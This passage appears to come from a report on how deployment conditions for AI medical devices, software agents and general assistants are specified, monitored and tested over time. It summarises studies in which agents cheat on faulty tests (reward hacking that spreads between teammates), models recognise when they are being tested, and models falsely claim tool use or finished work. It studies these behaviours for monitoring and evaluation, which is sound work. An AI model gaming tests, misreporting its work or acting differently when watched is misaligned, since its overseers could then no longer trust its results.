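Few AI-enabled medical devices have a predetermined change control plan. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2026), Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found 794, of which 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). The FDA authorised the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023.

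The researchers also found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, an arrangement for notifying users for 74%, and an impact assessment for 72%. All four were available for 72%. Where an item was missing, the FDA may have seen it even though the maker did not publish it. Hospitals still need this information, because an update can change the program's performance for their patients. Among the plans with a notification arrangement, 70% used changes to labelling or instructions, which a busy radiology department could easily miss, and only 30% used direct correspondence.

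Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and attribute it to unidentified barriers. They found that makers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, so inexperience is probably not the main reason. Timing may be part of the reason, since the final guidance appeared in December 2024, almost two years into the study's three-year period. Plans are also optional, as officials explained in the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025) webinar, and a maker with no significant change in mind has little reason to write one. Others may not know early enough what they will want to change. A survey of makers could help distinguish these explanations. The 5.4% counts plans rather than the updates made under them, so the share of devices changed this way may be even lower.

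### The FDA's work on performance in use

The FDA also requested comment on 30 September 2025 on how AI devices perform after sale, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). It wrote that makers evaluate many AI devices mainly with old data or static benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked which measures people use, where their data come from, what triggers a closer evaluation, how they respond when a device performs worse, and how clinicians' use of a device affects it over time. It was particularly interested in methods already in use at scale.

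On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. The agency asked for views on monitoring after sale, among other topics (FDA, 2026). These are the right questions, but the request created no duties, and the FDA said that it was neither draft nor final guidance. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October the agency put AI among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

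The most practical step came in December 2026, when the FDA hired ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, to build a national system for monitoring clinical AI (Yesil, 2026, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*). ECRI will analyse more than 12 months of data from a group of hospitals and publish dashboards and evaluation reports. It will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so results will not come soon.

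Pooling data from hospitals would help with rare diagnoses, since Pal and colleagues' small set of admissions included few of them. But a national average could hide the results from the hospital that had just introduced the electromagnetic sensor. The system will be much more useful if hospitals also report changes in their equipment and procedures, and record what clinicians did after each warning. Otherwise ECRI could mistake a hospital that responds well to warnings for one with a failing model.

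### Monitoring duties in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance and safety throughout its life, and to use the results to update their assessment of its risks. They must revise a safety report at least every two years for medium-risk devices and at least every year for higher-risk ones. They must also report a statistically significant rise in certain less serious incidents, so a gradual decline in performance could become reportable before any single case causes serious harm, provided someone recognises the incidents.

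The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk AI systems, including many medical devices. Makers will need a monitoring system that lets them check whether a product still meets the Act's requirements, and they can build it into the one they already have for device law. Hospitals will have to monitor the AI system according to its instructions and inform the maker when they find a serious risk. This could give makers some of the information they lack, but only if they specify in the instructions which changes matter. Hospital staff told only to "monitor performance" would probably not mention a new way of placing feeding tubes.

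An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that need outside assessment under existing product law, as many medical devices do.

The EU has its own version of the change control plan. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the maker defined it in advance, but that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A proposed reform would add such plans to medical device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that the plans would cover only changes that makers can anticipate when they apply, and that makers of innovative devices often cannot do this. A European maker would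 then have the same difficulty with the electromagnetic sensor as an American one.

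## Software agents

A software agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment system. Other companies run many of these tools, so a company that uses an agent may not know when one of them has changed, whereas a hospital usually knows when it has bought a new X-ray machine.

### What the specification has to name

Suppose the shop that cut its returns period now has an agent that looks up orders, answers customers and issues refunds. Its deployment specification needs at least nine factors:

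| Factor | Example of an entry | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Supplier and dated version | The supplier |
| Surrounding software | The program that runs the model, and its standing instructions | Its supplier or the shop |
| Tools and interfaces | Order search, payments and email, each with a version | Each tool's supplier |
| Permissions | Refunds up to £50 without approval | The shop's managers |
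| Data freshness | Stock figures at most an hour old | Whoever runs the database |
| Stored memory | Notes on past cases, kept for 90 days | The agent, in the course of its work |
| Organisational rules | Returns within 14 days | The shop's managers |
| Users | Customers writing in English, and shop staff | Nobody in particular |
| Other agents | The warehouse's ordering agent | Its owner |

The surrounding software, often called a harness, gives the model its instructions, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. Permissions belong in the specification even though they don't affect how well the agent works. If managers raise an agent's refund limit from £50 to £500, it may make mistakes as often as before, but the worst of them will cost ten times as much.

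The list needs to include memory and users because the same change can affect two users differently. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a statistics tool that begins to require an extra setting. A light user's agent may fail once and then correct itself. Another user's agent has stored the old way of calling the tool, along with a reporting procedure that depends on it, so the change may disrupt all of that user's reports. Tests that start with an empty memory would cover only the light user. Qian and colleagues examined 15 public benchmarks (shared sets of test tasks) and found none that made such a change partway through and compared its knock-on effects on users with different stored histories.

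With only three values each, these nine factors give 19,683 cells, so the shop would have to settle for testing pairs of values.

### Changes without notice

A software supplier can change a tool for all its customers in minutes, whereas rebuilding a junction takes weeks and drivers can see the work. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the shop's nine factors changes at random, on average once every three months. At this hypothetical rate, something will change about every ten days, and the chance that nothing has changed since a test 30 days ago is only about 5%. A list of factors can therefore go out of date quickly even if each one seems fairly stable.

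The shop can easily detect some of these changes by storing a description of each tool's interface and comparing it with the current one every day. This would catch a renamed field, but not a change in what a field means. For example, if the payment tool's "order total" starts to include postage, the interface looks the same but the agent begins to refund too much.

A model can also change without any visible sign, because a supplier can update it under a fixed version name (Zhang and Esposito, *Reliability of AI Agents*, 2026). The shop can ask for advance notice in its contract, but it also needs to run a few test cases every day.

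Interfaces cause many of the problems that developers report. Qian and colleagues cite an analysis of 998 bug reports from the frameworks that developers use to build agents. Misuse of an interface accounted for 33% of the reports and incompatible interfaces for 22%. These figures include ordinary programming mistakes as well as changes by suppliers, so they don't measure how often a working agent fails because a tool has changed.

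### A certified operating domain for agents

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose an operational design domain for language-model agents. Five dimensions, which they call "independently certifiable", define it:

- physical configuration, such as obstacles
- perceptual configuration, such as working sensors and visibility
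- contextual configuration, such as the time of day and how many people are present
- governance configuration, meaning who has authorised what, and where
- social or normative context, such as privacy

Software estimates the current state of the surroundings and decides whether that state is inside the domain. The decision is yes or no, and the same estimate must always produce the same decision so that an auditor can check it later. Within the domain, an "autonomy envelope" sets how independently the agent may act, which actions and tools it may use, and how long it may work before a checkpoint. In the paper's only worked example, a care robot has to visit three residents. The corridor to one room is dim, so the robot may go there only at reduced speed. Another room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the software blocks that visit.

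The five dimensions are harder to apply to the shop's agent, which has no body. The nearest equivalent of the physical configuration is the set of installed and working tools, which software can check. For the perceptual configuration, software can check the age of the data if each source supplies a reliable timestamp. The time of day is easy to check. Governance is easy to check where the rule is a setting, such as the £50 limit, but not where a staff handbook allows refunds "at the manager's discretion". Bensalem and colleagues list translating informal policies into checkable rules as an open problem. The social dimension is the hardest to check. For example, whether the agent may discuss an order with the customer's husband depends on facts about the family that the shop doesn't have.

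The dimensions also probably cannot be certified independently. Bensalem and colleagues accept that the dimensions may interact but treat them separately when deciding whether a state is inside the domain. Suppose the specification allows the agent to issue a £40 refund and to use payment data up to an hour old. Each rule is reasonable alone, but together they allow the agent to repeat a refund that a member of staff made half an hour ago. The specification needs a rule for the combination, such as requiring a fresh check of the payment record before every refund.

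The model is outside the five dimensions and enters the proposal through its probabilities. One layer of checks tests the agent's plan against the request and the rules, a second tests the conditions, and a third monitors the actions. If the layers do their jobs with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the whole system is safe with a probability of at least

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2

If the probability for each layer is 98%, this gives 94%. Bensalem and colleagues say that someone has to estimate all these probabilities again when the model changes. Supporting a figure of 98% at the 95% confidence level takes about 150 independent runs without a failure, and an agent's runs are often not independent.

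If a new model means testing all three layers, the shop might as well test the whole system, since 150 runs without any failure would support 98% for the whole. Separate layers would save work when a change affects only one of them, as a new returns rule might. Bensalem and colleagues argue for the design but don't test it on an agent. The autonomy envelope is probably the part a company could use soonest. If the payment data are too old, for example, the agent could keep answering questions but need approval for refunds.

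### Revised instructions in different surrounding software

Companies often give an agent a skill, which is a set of written instructions for a particular job, and revise it as the job changes. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (Vo, Doshi and Sheinin, 2026) tested whether the effect of a revision depends on the model and the surrounding software, using two related skills from an IBM system. In one, the agent divides a company's revenue among nine computer applications according to how much processing, memory and traffic each uses. In the other, it also works out what the applications cost to run.

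Each skill had two versions of its instructions. The researchers ran both versions with three models in two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, ten times for each combination, which made 240 runs. They checked the tools the agent used, the order of its steps and the records it stored, as well as the final figures. For the revenue skill, the shorter version had 904 words instead of 1,379 and left out many of the exact requirements. The average share of checks passed was:

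| Model | Claude Code, longer version | Claude Code, shorter version | Codex, longer version | Codex, shorter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.5% | 95.7% | 95.0% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.5% | 86.8% | 95.5% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.0% | 88.8% | 92.2% | 92.6% |

A team that tested the shorter instructions with GPT-5.6-Sol in Claude Code would have found no harm in them. If the team had then switched to Codex, the agent's pass rate on the checks would have been 13 points lower than with the longer instructions. Technical errors are unlikely to explain this drop, since nine of the ten Codex runs with each version had no serious ones. The Sonnet results are less reliable because only one of its ten Codex runs with the longer version had no serious technical errors. For the second skill, the versions differed by at most 4.6 points.

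This is good evidence that a specification should name the model, the harness and the instructions as one combination. It is weaker evidence about the effect of shortening instructions, because the versions also differed in content. Vo and colleagues did not test what happens when a tool's interface changes.

The final figures were right in 175 of the 240 runs, but 162 of those runs failed at least one other check. In 24 of the 120 revenue runs, for example, the agent didn't read its stored data back from the database as instructed. Skipping this step does harm only if the database stores something wrongly. The researchers chose the checks themselves and did not rate how serious each failure was, so some of the deviations in the 162 runs may not matter.

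Writing the checks also exposed gaps in the instructions. On one server, there was no defensible way to divide memory use among the applications. The test's expected value was zero, but some runs produced another figure, and the instructions did not specify which was right. A failed test can therefore be a reason to revise the specification instead of the agent.

Vo and colleagues calculated the expected figures from live data for each run instead of storing them. They estimate that a single stored set for the second skill would have had at least one wrong figure in 80 of its 120 runs. The shop could do the same by having each test look up the current returns period.

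### Progress hidden by a change of reviewers

Zhang and Esposito studied an agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026, in 14 batches, on nine areas such as delays, interruptions and sound quality. One reviewer scored interviews in every batch. A second joined on 21 May and gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower for interviews in the same batches.

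In the batch of 10 August, the second reviewer scored 112 of 260 interviews, or 43%. This lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 standard deviations compared with 9 May, when the first reviewer had worked alone. Zhang and Esposito estimate that the agent had improved by 0.48 since then, but the average rose by only 0.13. Over the whole period, the raw scores showed no trend, while the adjusted scores rose by 0.53.

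The improvement is probably real, because the first reviewer's scores also rose and support requests about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to requests about technical problems. But a single correction for strictness would not have been enough, since the second reviewer was much harsher than the first about delays, about as harsh about frozen video, and less likely to report a critical failure.

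Reviewers are part of the test rather than the agent's surroundings, so the test record should list each reviewer by name with what they scored. Having some overlap between reviewers in every batch, or having each new reviewer score the same set of old recordings, would keep the results comparable.

The agent's performance also changed without a new release from the firm. The largest jump, 0.34 standard deviations, came between 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the latest release. Someone may have changed a setting without recording it, or the supplier may have updated the model without changing its name. The mix of candidates may also have changed, since software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. Zhang and Esposito could not tell which explanation was right, partly because the scored recordings did not include information about the job or the candidate. If the firm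 had logged the type of job with each recording, they could have reweighted the scores to match the earlier mix of jobs.

They used this movement to estimate how long an evaluation stays useful. The unexplained movement was typically 0.086 standard deviations a week. If the weekly movements are independent, they add up to about 0.086 × √5 = 0.19 after five weeks. Including the uncertainty that remained at the last evaluation, the total is 0.20, which is as much as the scores changed around the firm's largest release. After five weeks without an evaluation, the firm could no longer tell whether a change of that size had happened.

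This is one of the few attempts to measure the kind of validity window that Gilda and Gilda proposed, but the 95% interval runs from 1 to 21 weeks. Most of the movement came from the single jump in May, and without it the data are consistent with no unexplained movement. The five-week estimate is therefore a poor guide for other agents, though the firm's list of releases clearly missed something important.

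### Stale data

An agent can reason correctly and still give a wrong answer because its data are old. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) simulated a company's software licences, staff, prices and contracts and recorded the date of every change. An agent then answered 180 questions, mostly from a cache, a stored copy of the data. *ChurnBench* counted a wrong answer as a freshness error if the answer would have been right when the software last refreshed the data behind it.

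In one setting, the software refreshed staff and licence records daily, prices weekly and contract terms every 30 days. In the other, it never refreshed anything. The numbers of freshness errors were:

| | Cache built 1 day earlier | Cache built 28 days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled refresh | 7 | 4 |
| No refresh | 7 | 45 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that stale answers depend on the cache's refresh schedule, not on how long ago the cache was first built. The age of each record still matters, and the schedule works because it limits that age.

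Of the 45 errors, 20 came from prices and 25 from staff and licence records. None came from contract terms, which rarely changed. The risk therefore depends on how often a record changes as well as how often the software refreshes it. If a record changes every *m* days on average and the software refreshes it every *r* days, the copy is on average *r*/2 days old. When *r* is much smaller than *m*, the chance that the copy is out of date is about

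*r*/(2*m*)

A price that changes every 100 days and is refreshed weekly is out of date 3.5% of the time. A contract that changes once a year and is refreshed every 30 days is out of date about 4% of the time. A specification that says only "prices refreshed weekly" therefore doesn't give readers enough information to work out how often the prices are out of date. It should also give the measured rate of change, and someone should review the schedule if that rate rises.

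The specification should also require a log of when the software last refreshed each kind of record. Singh and colleagues counted how often the agent met expired data, and the count was zero both with the schedule on, because the software refreshed everything before it expired, and with the schedule off, because it never checked. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes how a similar failure can occur outside a simulation. After a service began to time out, the system used stored or default values. These had the right format, so the logs showed no failures while wrong approvals rose for one group of requests.

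ChurnBench used invented data, one model and one kind of business, so its error counts do not carry over to real companies. The difference between 4 and 45 is too large to be chance, but the one between 7 and 4 means little. Even with the schedule on, the agent answered only 65% of the questions correctly after 28 days. Most of its other mistakes were on questions about figures the researchers had not entered in the system's data register, so for this agent the incomplete register caused more mistakes than stale records did.

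### Expired web tasks

Benchmarks that use real websites give an idea of how quickly an agent's test cases expire. Mind2Web, from 2023, has 2,350 tasks on 137 sites. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 of them in *An Illusion of Progress?* and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. If the tasks expired steadily over two years, about a quarter of them expired each year. However, some may have been faulty from the start, and an agent can sometimes complete a task even if the recorded route no longer works.

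A more recent test of 100 tasks on live sites had the same problem. *WebFovea* (2026) reports that 13 reference answers were out of date or used a different definition, and that the researchers could not reach 16 sites from their network.

Teams also handle expired tasks in different ways. *RMSWeb* (2026) kept 588 of the 643 tasks in WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses 15 live websites, and moved the dates in tasks such as hotel bookings into the future. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), one developer excluded 55 tasks as impossible, although many were only difficult, and another made a task easier by asking for a recipe with at least 4.5 stars instead of five. An agent that completed 500 tasks, all of them among the 588, would score 78% on the full set and 85% on the shorter one, and both scores would appear as WebVoyager results.

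Removing expired tasks can skew the benchmark, because the remaining tasks tend to come from the sites that have changed least. An agent that can't cope with redesigned sites may then seem to improve each time the maintainers remove tasks. To avoid this, they should replace an expired task with a new one on the same site, if the site still exists, and publish how many tasks they removed and why.

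### Frozen copies and live tests

Testers can avoid expiry by using frozen copies of websites. They can repeat the same test at any time, so any change in score comes from the agent or from chance. But as the live sites change, the copies resemble them less, and the test covers current conditions less well even though it still runs without errors. Copies are also incomplete. Xue and colleagues note that an agent using saved pages can only follow the recorded route. A working replica lets the agent explore, but replicas take so much work to build that benchmarks include only a few sites. *WebForge* (2026) describes this as a three-way trade-off between realism, repeatability and scale.

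Live tests use current websites, but their results are hard to compare over time. If an agent's score falls from 80% to 75%, the agent may have got worse or the sites may have got harder. *RMSWeb* tests all its models in the same period, so they can be compared fairly with each other but not with last year's results. To compare across years, its makers could rerun last year's agent today, unless the supplier has withdrawn the model.

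For *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different periods of the web, and kept the content and the 231 goals the same across designs. One small model that worked from labelled screenshots completed between 2.6% and 21.4% of the tasks, depending on the design. When the same model read the pages' code instead, the range was only 20.4% to 27.8%. The specification should therefore also record how an agent reads pages. Training another model on the oldest design made it sensitive to design changes, as it completed 23% of tasks on that design but 9.7% on a modern one.

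Today's best agents are much stronger than the small open models in this experiment and may cope better. The designs also cover decades of change, far more than an agent would encounter between two releases. The method is still useful because a company could save each new version of a site and keep testing on all of them.

Most teams should use both frozen and live tests, because together they help locate a problem. If the score falls only on the live sites, the sites have probably changed. If it also falls on the frozen copies, the agent has probably changed. The frozen tests serve as an anchor set, and the live tests show whether that set still resembles actual use.

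Live tests need regular maintenance. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) has a written policy for its benchmark, under which researchers periodically check by hand the 23 web addresses and 20 tasks that depend on live data, give every change a new version number, and keep the old versions. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) reduces the need for such checks by setting goals that agents can reach through many sites and using a judge able to grade answers that change over time. *WebFovea* suggests storing a dated screenshot with each reference answer, which would show whether the answer was once right.

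*Emergence WebVoyager* recommends formally removing any task that becomes impossible and recalculating all earlier scores. This works only if every team has published its result for each task, and it doesn't help with tasks that are still possible but have become harder.

### Other agents

An agent may also behave differently when it can see what other agents have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and the instructions forbade the tricks that would pass it.

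When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when they could see a teammate's cheat that the system had marked as accepted. The share fell only to 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected almost every cheat they could see. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test instead, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

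Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. But they show that a good test result for an agent working alone may not apply to the same agent in a team. Bensalem and colleagues' proposal doesn't yet cover this, because its checks trace the agent's authority back to one human user and don't examine messages from other agents.

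For an agent that works in a team, the specification should state whose work the agent can see and whether that work has a label such as "accepted". The tests should include teammates that make mistakes and break rules, and should use the same standing instructions as the real system. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents without teammates cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, agents with nothing yet in their team's record cheated in 4 of 68.

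## Open-ended assistants

The shop can list the jobs its agent does, but the maker of a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can't. People use these products to draft letters, ask about symptoms, plan holidays and write software, and nobody approves each use in advance. Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, found more than 3,000 distinct work tasks in a sample of conversations. The ten most common made up only 24% of the sample.

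The mix of uses also changes fast. Writing has fallen from 34% to 21% of requests to ChatGPT since July 2024, and practical advice is now the most common use, at 28.1% (Rijo, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, 2026). The share of requests about work has fallen from 51.6% to 32.2% (Rijo, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, 2026).

Some of the change happens because the models improve. An assistant that gets better at making pictures will receive more requests for them, whereas a driverless car doesn't encounter more rain because it gets better at driving in it. OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026, and multimedia then grew to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng in *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026). *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) followed individual users and found that their topics became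 more varied over time, with a marked rise after GPT-4o was released. The timing suggests that the model contributed, though the users were also gaining experience.

### Whether an assistant can have a specification

One response is to stop listing uses and test general abilities and serious hazards instead. A list of uses would be out of date within months, and Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clio* that it is hard to anticipate every risk of a general-purpose system. Abilities also carry over between uses. An assistant that misreads tables will make mistakes in both tax returns and laboratory reports, so one test of reading tables is evidence about both. For the worst hazards, frequency hardly matters, because an assistant should refuse to help someone make a biological weapon however rarely users ask.

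Supporters of stating deployment conditions reply that otherwise nobody can tell what a result covers. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three research teams that each claimed their agent was general. One agent handled objects indoors, another did so indoors and outdoors, and the third completed tasks on travel, information and shopping websites, so the claims can't be compared. The survey proposes a shared hierarchy of domains and tasks, perhaps based on an official classification of industries, in which each team would have to mark where its agent performs well.

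Overall scores also depend on the mix of uses, as they did for the pictures of cats and dogs. If an assistant gives bad answers to 2% of writing requests and 6% of all others, the fall in writing from 34% to 21% of requests raises the assistant's overall rate of bad answers from 4.6% to 5.2%.

Even the results of hazard tests can depend on the test conditions, because a model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It classified 99% to 100% of the records from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about real use if the model can recognise the test.

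A team can show that a model is able to do something dangerous without knowing how often anyone asks for it, but it can't claim that 95% of answers are good without saying which requests it means. An open-ended assistant's usage policy already serves as a permissive specification, because it excludes some uses and allows the rest. The assistant's maker can add a dated record of what people ask for, with the test evidence for each part. A company that builds a narrower product on the same model has an easier job. For example, a bank whose assistant answers only questions about mortgages can write an ordinary specification and enforce it.

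### Mapping use from conversation logs

Assistant makers increasingly produce such a record from their own logs. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues described the method used by Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude. Clio starts with a random sample of conversations, and the main study used a million from free and individual paid accounts. A language model summarises each conversation by answering a question such as what task the user wanted done. Other software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups similar summaries into clusters. A language model then titles and describes each cluster based on examples from it, and the system arranges thousands of small clusters under a few dozen broad headings.

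These steps include privacy protections. The models are told to leave private details out of the summaries and descriptions. The system discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any cluster whose description still includes private information. Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the final clusters when they audited a run on 5,000 conversations. But they give no mathematical guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) has since presented a way to extract private information from such summaries. A maker should therefore treat even the finished map as sensitive.

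Clio is cheap to run, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations in 2024, and seems accurate for broad categories. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, it assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for guessing. Real conversations are messier, and the test didn't measure whether Clio would detect a small new use, which matters more for keeping a specification up to date.

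### Comparing periods and writing tests

Anthropic (2026) compared a week of use in February 2026 with a sample from the previous November. On its consumer service, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations to 19%, coursework fell from 19% to 12%, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. An unchanged test suite that adequately covered only November's ten most common tasks would have gone from covering 24% of conversations to at most 19% in three months.

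Almost all the tasks in February's sample had appeared in earlier ones, but this is weak evidence that people had stopped inventing uses. Anthropic had sorted conversations into a fixed list of tasks from a US database of occupations, so an unfamiliar use would probably have gone under the closest task on the list. Clusters are better for finding new uses but harder to compare, because their boundaries move if a team clusters each period separately. The team can avoid this by clustering both periods together and then counting the conversations from each period in each cluster.

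Testing 3,000 clusters separately would raise many false alarms, but large samples let the team set a much stricter threshold. If a cluster grows from 100 conversations in a million to 200, the increase is about seven times what chance would typically produce. The team should count accounts as well as conversations, because one busy user or automated program could produce all the growth.

Seasonal changes in use cause false alarms too. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to winter holidays. In a later report, Anthropic (2026) found that tax questions in the United States were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May. It now samples conversations every day instead of for one week per report, which will make it possible to compare use with a baseline for the same time of year.

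The last step is to write tests for clusters that are new or growing. In the February data, sales outreach and automated trading each at least doubled their share of the traffic from other companies' software. For trading, the testers could ask specialists to write realistic requests from the cluster's description, so that no customer's conversation ends up in the test suite. They could then run the new tests through the same summarising and clustering software. If the tests fall into a different cluster from the real requests, they probably aren't realistic enough. The order of work should depend on the cost of mistakes as well as on growth, since a mistake in a trade can cost far more than one in a sales email.

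A map can also expose errors in existing safeguards. Tamkin and colleagues compared the clusters that Anthropic's safety filters flagged with those that a language model rated as worrying. The filters wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and players discussing the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. They also often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation. Each error is a good candidate for a new test.

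### Tests built from production traffic

A developer can build tests from users' past conversations instead of from a description of use. Williams and colleagues call their version deployment simulation. They take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will behave badly after release. Once the model is released, the developers measure the same share in real traffic to check the forecast.

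OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in how often models produced forbidden content. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, predicted 7. The simulation's typical error was a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 bad replies in 100,000 might mean 15 or about 7.

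Simply assuming that nothing would change from the previous model did nearly as well. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better overall. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, but developers learn which categories those are only after release. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

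The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers can reduce, rather than from old traffic. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 both its predecessor's conversations and its own, and estimated that the difference between the two sets would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that traffic from the previous release is recent enough for most purposes if the new model is only moderately better.

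Forecasts from older traffic are less accurate. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who shared them in return for free use of ChatGPT. The researchers used conversations from 2023 and 2024, when people used assistants differently. For example, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that writing often made up a third to a half of each month's conversations in the Australian part of WildChat in 2023 and early 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. That is surprisingly good for data two or three years old, and outside researchers can use WildChat without access to a company's logs.

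Errors differed greatly between kinds of failure, which the average does not show. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times larger for six categories connected with agents, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. This figure needs some caution because the same post gives an average error of only 3.6 times for a group of eight categories that includes those six. The two figures must use different averages, and a few extreme misses probably account for the larger one. Larger errors in the agent categories still make sense, because about two-thirds of the WildChat sample consisted of conversations with at most two user messages, which include little of the long work with tools that people now give to agents.

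Recent traffic is also a poor guide to how people will use a new model that can do something its predecessor couldn't. Conversations from before the April image release would have included few of the requests that followed it. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to such a jump in ability. Developers could search old logs for requests that the earlier model refused or failed, since people may try them again once a model can fulfill them. They could also release the new ability to a small group first and build tests from how that group uses it.

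Replaying conversations is harder with agents because the files and websites they used may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' replies for 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. At first, a model asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the imitating model had access to the original session, the code from that time, and past tool replies.

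### Rare uses and hidden intentions

A map of common uses is a poor way to find rare dangerous ones. Suppose a system samples a million conversations and drops any cluster with fewer than 50. A use that makes up 0.004% of conversations would supply about 40, so it would be dropped. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts traffic at over 2.5 billion messages a day, and 0.004% of that is over 100,000 messages. The threshold also removes conditions seen only once, so a team that wants to estimate the missing mass has to count them before the system discards them.

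For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off Clio's minimum cluster size and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to accounts. This has helped it detect coordinated abuse, such as many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic without breaking the rules in any single conversation. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio still isn't useful for detecting a single case of extreme misuse.

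Production traffic has a similar limit. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The chance of missing such rare failures is the strongest practical reason to keep separate hazard tests, whatever the map includes.

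Logs also don't show why someone is asking. A question about the fatal dose of a medicine may come from a nurse, a novelist or someone in danger, and the right answer may differ. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe wanted to know whether users were children, elderly people or doctors, because this changes the stakes. Even ordinary intent is hard to classify. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.82 on whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal use, but 0.55 on what the user was trying to do. Only 35% of the conversations that the classifier labelled as self-expression really were.

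Testers can partly account for this by varying the user. They could ask the same medical question with signs that it comes from a nurse, with signs of distress, and with no clues about the user, and decide the right answer for each version.

### Categories that go out of date

The categories used to map an assistant's uses also need revision. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used Claude, because more people were giving it long tasks to complete. It added a classifier that sorts conversations into more than 30 types by what Claude produces, such as an explanation, a report or an app. Before that change, a request to explain a spreadsheet and a request to build one could have counted as the same task. Anthropic expects classification to remain "a moving target".

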